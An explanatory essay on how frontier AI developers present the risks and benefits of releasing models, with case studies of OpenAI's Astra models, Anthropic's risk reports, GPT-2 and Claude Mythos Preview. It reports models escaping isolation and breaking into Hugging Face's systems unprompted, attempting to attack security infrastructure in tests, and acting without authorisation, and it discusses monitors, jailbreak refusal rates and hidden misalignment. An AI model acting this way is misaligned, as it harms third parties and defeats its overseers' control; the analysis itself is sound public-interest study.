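# How the risks and benefits of releasing frontier AI systems are explained to the public

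## What is decided when a frontier model is released, and what is the public told?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can translate a letter, write software and answer questions about laboratory chemistry. A company that has finished such a model must choose who may use it and on what terms. In explaining that choice, it tells the public something about what the model can do, what could go wrong and what people stand to gain. The study of such statements, called risk communication, is about five decades old and has dealt mostly with chemicals, nuclear power and medicines, and far less with AI.

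In policy debates, "frontier" often implies that a model may be dangerous. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a paper on the website of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reserves the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It gives three reasons why such models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and nobody can reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model or easily stop its capabilities from spreading. A model can be ahead of its rivals before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

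### From internal use to downloadable weights

Arguments about release often sound as if there were two choices, open and closed. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access among the systems of 2018 to 2022. A rough version of that gradient, with one option added for models whose most dangerous functions stay locked, looks like this:

| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can still do |
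|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | Monitor and stop any use, if its controls hold |
| Vetted testers | A chosen group, sometimes a growing one | Watch for problems, then widen or end access |
| Restricted functions | Everyone, but only approved users get the dangerous functions | Refuse requests, withdraw approval |
| Free or paid access through a website or programming interface | Anyone who accepts the terms | Monitor, limit the volume of use, block users |
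| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Very little |
| Fully open | The same people, who also get the training data and code | Very little |

Release means making a model available outside the company that built it, whether to a dozen testers or to everyone. A restricted release gives only selected users access to the model or to its most dangerous functions. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model without asking anyone.

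The lower part of the table is so different from the rest because other people have copies of the model on their own machines. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that hosts its own model can block a user at any time, whereas a malicious user with a local copy can work unobserved. People who download a model can also weaken or switch off its safety controls. But a local copy also benefits a clinic that does not want to send patient data to an outside firm, or a researcher who needs the model to stay the same from one month to the next. Users of a hosted model have to accept that the company may watch what they type and may change the model without notice.

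A model can be available to download but too expensive for most people to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large downloadable model from Meta, took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors at early-2025 prices, even in a compressed form. Small models derived from R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran on a personal computer. People who are told only that a model is "downloadable" will not know whether teenagers can run it or only institutions such as universities.

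Access restrictions also sometimes fail. People inside a closed group share passwords and files, and in 2022 the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer began offering hosted access, according to Solaiman. When a company announces that only selected users will get a model, it is describing what it intends, and other people may still get access.

Keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger either. OpenAI wrote in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It had recently run an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. According to its own account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of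 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. When a company says it has not released a model, the public therefore learns who can use it, but only partly how safe it is.

### Who decides, and who lives with the result

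The company mostly decides whether to release a model. In 2023, Solaiman found no standards body with authority over release, and the procedure OpenAI has since published in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is internal. Staff test the model and write a report on whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, they write a second report on the safeguards and how well they work. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, assesses the remaining risk. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI also undertakes to work with independent evaluators on deeper tests, but only "when available and feasible".

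Competition affects the company's decision, though the company may be badly informed about its competitors. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay of 30 November 2026 in which OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that pausing training and evaluation that September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

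Far more people bear the consequences of a release than take part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose to be in OpenAI's test. Public authorities can sue, but only after the harm has happened. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is also unclear who should be responsible for misuse by a third party. Solaiman cites a survey in which only about half of language technology researchers thought that the professionals who build such systems should be.

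### Hazard, risk and benefit at a swimming pool

Suppose a town plans a public swimming pool. The deep water is a hazard, meaning that it can do harm. Risk depends on how likely that harm is and how bad it would be, so a pool that nobody can enter is a hazard with almost no risk. If the town puts up a fence and hires a lifeguard, the remaining chance of drowning is the residual risk. The benefit is what people gain, such as exercise, relief from the heat, and a place for children to learn to swim.

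In an invented example, three people drowned in the river each decade before the pool opened. Most swimmers then left the river, and now one person drowns there and one in the pool each decade. Absolute risk is the total chance and size of a harm, which for the pool is one death a decade. Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the pool and the risk under a stated baseline, the situation used for comparison. If the baseline is the town before the pool opened, the marginal risk is 2 − 3 = −1, so the pool prevents one death a decade. If the baseline is instead a town that had already closed the river to swimmers, the pool adds one death a decade.

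A risk comparison explains one risk by setting it beside another, as when a mayor tells parents that the pool is safer than the drive to it. Parents who have just read about a drowning in the next town may judge the pool far more dangerous than the statistics suggest, a judgement researchers call perceived risk.

The hazard in an AI model is usually a capability, such as skill at breaking into computers. Uplift is how much using a model improves a person's performance at a task, often a harmful one. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. The "Critical" threshold is for abilities that create a kind of threat with no ready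 precedent.

When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, it is mostly describing the harm the model could do. The likelihood of that harm depends on the safeguards and on who uses the model. The company may also lack direct evidence that the model crossed the threshold. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second rulebook that the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, explains this practice.

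Terms for the size of a harm need the same care, because two documents from the same company, on overlapping subjects, set very different thresholds. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In the Frontier Governance Framework, "systemic" risks include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. The monetary thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

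### What the public gets to read

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on what safeguards a model's capabilities require before training or release continues. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and was revising it again in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. A framework covers models in general, often ones that do not exist yet, while a system card is published with a particular model and describes its tests, safeguards and known problems.

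A risk report gives the developer's overall assessment of the danger and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The name varies with the law. OpenAI writes a "Safety and Security Model Report" for the European Union, and the same kind of report is called a "Transparency Report" for California. The launch post is the announcement on the company's website, and is probably the only one of these documents that a casual reader opens. In a government evaluation, a public body tests the model itself. OpenAI has urged governments to strengthen the institutions that test models before deployment, which suggests it does not consider the present arrangements sufficient.

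All of these except the government evaluation come from the developer, which chooses much of what they contain. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked danger, its reasoning for the decision and, above the High threshold, the safeguards. This list has no separate entry for benefits. OpenAI reserves the right to summarise or redact what it publishes, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

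Since November 2026, another type of document has been in preparation, a report by an outside assessor working within the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction limits what readers can check. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

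Critics think the access is too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Even under the current terms, readers would learn where an outsider wanted to look but could not, which a system card does not have to disclose.

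### One sentence, three aims

A developer may publish this information to inform a choice, to win acceptance, or to satisfy a legal duty. OpenAI professes all three purposes. It writes that it shares what it learns so that society can make "well-informed choices". Its Preparedness Framework has a chapter called "Building trust". OpenAI says its Frontier Governance Framework exists to explain how the company meets its regulatory obligations.

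In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI claims that its model GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

A hospital's IT manager could use that sentence to make a better decision about whether to install security updates faster. But she would also want to know how often the model succeeds, who will have access to it, and from what date.

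The same sentence can also help to win acceptance. OpenAI follows it by saying that the model requires stronger safeguards, so a reader may think that the company is candid and careful and that the product is remarkable. When the aim is acceptance, success depends on how people feel about the release, and they could feel reassured without being able to make better decisions.

The Frontier Governance Framework contains the legal version, which describes almost the same ability in specialist language. Its top tier for cyber offence is a model with tools that develops "functional zero-day exploits" in many hardened systems without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) A regulator can check whether the company has assessed its model against that tier and recorded the result. Compliance does not depend on whether the hospital's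 manager would understand the description.

A true sentence can honestly serve all three aims at once. But it is a mistake to treat success at one aim as success at another, as when a company takes a complete legal filing as proof that the public knows what to expect.

### Why a drug is easier to describe

Very little of how a medicine is approved and explained to patients applies to a frontier model. A medicine reaches the market with a named condition, a dose and results from trials on people, and an outside regulator has to approve it. Its leaflet can list how many patients in a hundred had headaches.

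Unlike a drug for a particular condition, a frontier model has no single use, and its risks vary widely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) names deceptive content, offensive cyber capabilities and biased outputs as harms, which have little in common except the technology. Some harms are hard to test for before launch. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations, exploratory, and thinks that monitoring after deployment may address it better than testing beforehand. OpenAI therefore has little to tell the public about that risk when it releases a model.

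Past cases are scarce too. Some of the gravest harms in the safety frameworks have never happened, so there is no frequency to report. In aviation and nuclear power, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Evidence from older models helps predict how a newer one will behave, but less reliably than data from ten thousand patients helps predict how the next patient will respond.

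Malicious users study a model's safeguards and look for ways around them, and they can share what they find. Methods of drawing out a model's abilities also keep improving, so OpenAI treats the result of any one round of capability tests as a lower bound. A capability figure in a system card can therefore be too low six months after release, even if it was accurate at the time.

The benefits and risks of a model often fall on different people, whereas a patient who takes a pill usually gets both the relief and the side effects and can weigh one against the other. OpenAI says that the capabilities which help defenders find and repair security flaws can also help attackers exploit them. A software firm with access to the model gets its flaws repaired, while a small clinic with old computers and no subscription may face the attacks without getting any help. If a company tells both of them that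 the benefits of release outweigh the risks, it is weighing the firm's gain against the clinic's loss, and the clinic has good reason to ask who agreed to that trade-off.

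## How do developers present the risks and benefits of a model they release?

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced OpenAI's scale of dangerous abilities to two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, safeguards must also meet that standard during development. The release rule does not require OpenAI to weigh one group's gain, such as a software firm's, against another's loss, such as a clinic's.

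The levels let a journalist convey danger in a single word. A reader who knows nothing about software exploits will understand that a model rated "Critical" is dangerous. But OpenAI tracks a danger this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It still treats long-range autonomy as a subject for research and handles persuasion under other policies, so a rating below High does not indicate whether a model could sway an election.

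Under its rule, OpenAI may release a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is no greater than the most it will tolerate, regardless of the model's benefits. A company that weighed benefits against risk would release the model if its benefits were greater than the remaining risk.

Leaving B out has some advantages. A company with a product to sell can always imagine a large benefit, and a ceiling on risk stops it from arguing that a possible cure for cancer makes up for a possible epidemic. The company also doesn't have to estimate the benefits, which it may be unable to do. However, T has no numerical value, so OpenAI's staff have to judge what "sufficiently" means for each model, and people who expect a model to do a lot of good will probably tolerate more risk from it. If so, benefits still affect the decision, but in a way that nobody outside the company can see. OpenAI does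 expect such benefits, and wrote in the same post that some of the most transformative ones would come from the capabilities it tracks as dangerous.

### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI first warned the public about Astra on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The night before, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

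OpenAI wrote that day that the preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, but it published no test scores. It was more specific about its precautions, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and monitors that check the model's written reasoning and can trigger an interruption. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On benefits, the company wrote that models with advanced cyber skills "should help defenders" find and fix flaws before attackers do. It expressed this hope about such models in general and did not estimate the size of the benefit. The company had given the news to a reporter first, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) led with the possible danger and the stricter security.

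On 18 August, OpenAI reported that monitoring, one of its precautions, added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It had not yet published a figure for the danger its precautions were meant to reduce. The company also wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to place Astra at the Critical level, the first of its models to reach that level, and it then published results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI did not fully trust the score because Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All of them were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra was able to run code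 of its own choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and needed far less output to do it. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

Experts also led tests of Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system so that an ordinary user could take full control.

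These results fit the threshold only loosely. The definition calls for "many" hardened critical systems, whereas OpenAI described a browser, an operating system and a browser component. The definition also requires a model to work without human intervention, and the phrase "expert-led" does not specify how much the experts helped. The loose fit does little harm, because a company that puts a model in too high a category ends up with more protection than it needed.

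Imprecise evidence about the safeguards would do more harm, because OpenAI relied on them to justify the release. They were meant to stop people from using Astra for attacks and to stop Astra from taking unauthorised actions. In tests of whether a model can be tricked into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and failed to refuse about one in twelve. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

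If each attempt by an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be about 51% (1 − 0.915⁸). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers behind the refusals, such as classifiers (programs that screen for signs of abuse) and closer monitoring of accounts it considers risky. But the company did not say how often an attack gets through all the layers, which is what a hospital's IT manager would most want to know.

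OpenAI tested whether its models would take unauthorised actions by giving them the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its agents had been taking when they broke into Hugging Face. It checked whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. With the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's text does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot tell how low Astra's true rate is likely to be. If Astra made no attempt in 20 tests, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 tests without an attempt, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

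OpenAI linked these results to its decision in a single sentence, saying it "believe[s]" that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It did not publish the level of risk it would have considered too high, and left further test results for the system card.

The rollout began on 3 September. OpenAI had planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. The capability results on the V8 flaws came from a version with Daybreak Blue access, so most people who read them would not get the abilities described. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Someone using ChatGPT might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running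 through the programming interface would stop.

Neither of the two posts about Astra's threshold gives a figure for how much defenders gain. In an earlier post, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, OpenAI gave numbers for a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to be more permissive about security work, saying it was extending its access programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These numbers show how many people may use the model, but not how many flaws they will repair. OpenAI presented the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found as evidence of danger, though they are perhaps the nearest thing to a measured benefit in the September post.

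### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its main risk assessment on a regular schedule rather than tying it to a particular launch. Under the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it issues a Risk Report every three to six months, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The reports should cover threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions, and be candid when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little marginal risk. Senior executives, the board and a separate oversight trust can veto large advances in capability. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, thezvi reads it as a plan that depends on trust rather than a set of commitments.

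The second such report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August. It is 186 pages long and also covers an internal model that Anthropic has no plans to release. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, identifies three threats in it: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic worked out the argument about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, more formally than the other two. The argument has eight claims, which in simpler words are:

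1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and that Anthropic has missed, should do little harm on average.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent it.
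6. If the hidden, pervasive kind did so, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

The claims work like a series of barriers. Even if a model had bad aims, it would still need the ability to act on them secretly and would have to get past the safeguards. The sixth claim is a weak barrier, so the argument depends heavily on the third.

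Anthropic supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the models under review, and its tests of their alignment. Each line by itself makes hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely", but Anthropic concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

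Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't share the same weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experience with earlier models leaves a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and that alignment tests miss a misaligned model one time in four but never flag an aligned one. A model that passes then has a 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.80), or roughly 6%, chance of being misaligned. But perhaps the earlier models looked aligned only because similar tests had missed a similar fault. In that case the 20% estimate was too low, and a pass would give Anthropic less assurance than it seems to.

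Anthropic raises a similar worry in its list of limitations, where it concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This objection also applies to OpenAI's trap for Astra. Anthropic also concedes that models might be better at acting in secret than it thinks, and that their abilities and inclinations could change suddenly as models grow.

### How the ratings moved

Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating for automated research stayed at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, suggests that Anthropic is less confident in that rating than before, because models now score near the top of its best tests, so the tests can no longer measure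 further progress well.

The rating for chemical and biological weapons changed because of a mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters that should have blocked conversations about biological weapons did not work on the platforms where outside contractors rate Claude's answers. *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, from the French technology site Clubic, gives the details. About 50,000 contractors had access, and they and others produced nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search them all, and it flagged 1,197. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises that deliberately tested the system's limits. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises and found no clearly worrying misuse.

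Anthropic nevertheless raised the rating from very low to low but not negligible, reasoning that a failure which had gone unnoticed for so long made other unnoticed failures more likely. That seems right given what the company knew, and the reasoning is easier to follow than OpenAI's step from test scores to "sufficiently". Although Anthropic doesn't put a number on "low", a reader can see what went wrong, how the company looked for harm and why it became less confident.

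### Who checked the report, and what Anthropic removed

Two reviewers examined the misalignment chapter, and neither was fully independent. One was an instance of Claude Mythos 5, which could search internal messages, confidential documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes, according to Clubic. It judged the chapter honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believes, but objected that one passage was too reassuring because a data-exclusion mechanism cited in the chapter had failed several times. Mythos 5 is one of the models Anthropic was assessing, so its criticism is more useful than its approval.

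The other reviewer was METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say it was based solely on the internal version of the report. Under the August terms, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it altogether, so the public might never have heard of a review that the company disliked. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced wider access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

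Anthropic also redacts its own documents. An earlier risk report, on the model Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company removes text that could help people misuse a model, as well as commercially sensitive text if publishing it would not benefit the public enough to justify the exposure. An internal team receives the removed passages. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets out its planned safety work, gives similar reasons for redactions. The company shares the full version with all full-time employees, the board and the oversight trust.

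Outsiders have to trust developers about whatever they do not disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally favourable commentary, thezvi was impressed that Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it did not have to, but was assuming that the company had not silently left out the worst.

The misalignment chapter covers the threat, then the eight claims and their limitations, and finally the overall level of risk. None of its headings concerns benefits. Anthropic had likewise introduced the February report as an evaluation of how far its systems pose catastrophic risk. The chapter ends with a rating of "low", and readers must infer that Anthropic considers this good enough to carry on.

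### The benefits, in a separate report

Anthropic presents the benefits of its work in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. It measures its progress against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take this progress "on faith", and she offers examples and figures as evidence.

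The examples of benefits differ a lot in how much they prove. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a full day. This comparison shows the size of the gain, at least in staff time. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that a team built with Claude flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. That figure measures the problem, not the help patients received. Amodei also quotes from a survey of 81,000 users, including a worker in Colombia who found time to cook with their mother. One such story doesn't show how common the experience is.

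Amodei says defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. OpenAI treated similar discoveries by Astra as evidence of danger. Both companies can be right, because finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone repairs it before an attacker exploits it. To judge the net effect, a reader would need to know how many of the flaws people had repaired, and how many of them attackers would otherwise have found.

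Anthropic also describes drawbacks in the report. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes the company's admission that safeguards sometimes block defenders and researchers as well as attackers. Legitimate users can apply for verification, but the review may take days or weeks, and some plans and platforms do not offer verification yet. Amodei also warns that the intelligence behind the protein work could help people make biological weapons. She gives numbers for the benefits but describes the dangers only as possibilities.

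### Meta's rule and the price of delay

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophes the company wants to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these catastrophes if it could not reduce the danger. It would not release a model that would give significant help towards one. Meta emphasised that it builds advanced AI because of the benefits to society, and it hoped that publishing the framework would encourage research on how to quantify both risks and benefits, so it presumably has no satisfactory method yet. Like OpenAI's thresholds, Meta's limit risk but do not specify an amount of benefit that could offset it.

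Delaying a release also deprives people of whatever good the model would have done. On 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but said that they give it greater confidence. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports one such delay, in which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September after a model in training got around its network isolation. To weigh that delay, a reader would need an estimate of what users lost in that time and how much the risk fell.

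OpenAI may soon publish more precise thresholds, though they could be harder for the public to interpret. Free Press Journal reports that the company proposed in its 30 November essay to base them mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Engineers could track perplexity closely, but the hospital's IT manager could not use it to estimate the chance of being attacked.

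### Can a reader check the trade-off?

The developers' reasons for secrecy explain only some of the omissions. A detailed account of a safeguard could help an attacker bypass it, and competitors could profit from details of how a company trains its models. Neither reason applies to most information about benefits. Attackers would gain little from learning how many hours a health agency saved or how many old flaws software makers had already repaired.

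A better explanation is that benefits are hard to measure. Before a launch, a developer can test whether a model breaks into a browser, but not what millions of people will do with it. Many benefits also depend on other people, such as the maintainer who repairs a flaw. Still, catastrophic harms are at least as hard to measure, and Anthropic devotes a long chapter to estimating one of them in words. A developer could estimate benefits just as roughly and explain how uncertain the estimate is.

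Anthropic largely puts risks and benefits in separate documents, but OpenAI mentions defenders in its warnings about Astra, and Amodei mentions weapons in her account of benefits. Developers almost always measure risks and benefits in different units. More importantly, their published rules limit risk without stating what benefit would justify the risk that remains, so readers cannot check whether or how a company weighed one against the other.

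| Document | Risk measure | Benefit measure | Baseline | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Critical level "cannot" be excluded | A general hope for defenders | Earlier models, at the High level | Pause work that lacks the stricter controls |
| OpenAI, 1 September | Critical level, attack tests, refusal rates | Access for defenders, without a figure for results | GPT-5.6 Sol | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
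| OpenAI, 18 November | Safety reviews at each stage | None in the statement about slower releases | Earlier, faster releases | Advance only after a safety review |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | Ratings in words for each threat | No heading in the misalignment chapter | The February ratings | No numerical cut-off; executives, board and trust can veto large advances |
| Anthropic, Public Benefit Report | Dangers in words | Cases, counts and time saved | Earlier working time, in some cases | None; it reports progress towards five goals |
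| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Help towards listed catastrophes | None in the thresholds | What people could do without the model | Stop development or withhold the model above set levels of risk |

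## What happens when a developer says a model is too dangerous to release?

Withholding a model loses the developer sales and deprives users, so one would expect the developer to explain with particular care why the danger outweighs the benefit. In four cases from 2019 to 2026, both the explanations and the dangers varied a great deal. OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2's writing, and Anthropic worried that they would misuse Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. In the third case, GPT-6.1 Astra did things nobody had authorised. The fourth concerns a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train.

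### GPT-2 and the phrase "too dangerous"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, but declined to publish the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. Its evidence was mostly samples of the model's writing and scores on language tests. GPT-2 was clearly more fluent than earlier models, but OpenAI had not measured whether it would help propagandists get more done.

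OpenAI called its decision to limit the release of GPT-2 an experiment in responsible disclosure. Journalists preferred "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement but remained in use. A sceptical blog post from 2026, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, still begins its history of such warnings with GPT-2.

OpenAI released a small version of the model at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and tested how convincing the text was. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. By that measure, the final release added little risk. By then, two graduate students had also built their own copy of the full-sized model with about $50,000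 worth of computing.

OpenAI wrote in November 2019 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Misuse of text is hard to detect, so some may have gone unnoticed, and the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the warning was false, though people often treat it as proof. It is also hard to show that the delay prevented anything. OpenAI had not specified how much misuse it expected or by when, so nothing that happened that year could have proved the warning right or wrong.

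### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's warning in April 2026 was much easier to test. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. Partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Describing most of the flaws would have helped attackers, so for some of them Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a secret document. Once the software's maker has fixed the flaw, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company already had the finding in April.

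The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model that month. Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. This was evidence from outside Anthropic of a jump in ability. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test does not show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company.

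With Project Glasswing, Anthropic also went some way towards weighing benefits against risks, by giving Mythos first to people whose work would protect others. A small clinic without access to the model, for example, could still install the repaired software.

Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the restricted model on the day of the announcement. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made its Mythos-class models generally available in June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. By October, Anthropic considered GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws. Holding Mythos back could therefore give defenders a head start of some months, but not lasting protection.

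### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, shortly before its planned release, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. A model that acts without authorisation can cause harm even when its user means well.

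"Didn't quite" suggests that the model narrowly failed, but readers can't tell from the phrase what the standard was or how often the model fell short of it. A model could fail by exceeding its instructions in one task out of twenty or in one out of ten thousand. A hospital's IT manager would want to know which kind of model OpenAI had nearly released.

Weeks earlier, OpenAI had published attack scores and refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra, which it did release. System cards accompany releases, so a shelved model may never get one. The public can therefore have the least evidence about the models that most worried their developers.

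### Anthropic's delay, and how outlets reported it

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is the brother of its president, published an essay. In it, Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken or would take by itself. Four of them concern the timing of models:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so this model did not exist yet. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.
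- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for catching misuse. Amodei gave no length for this pause.
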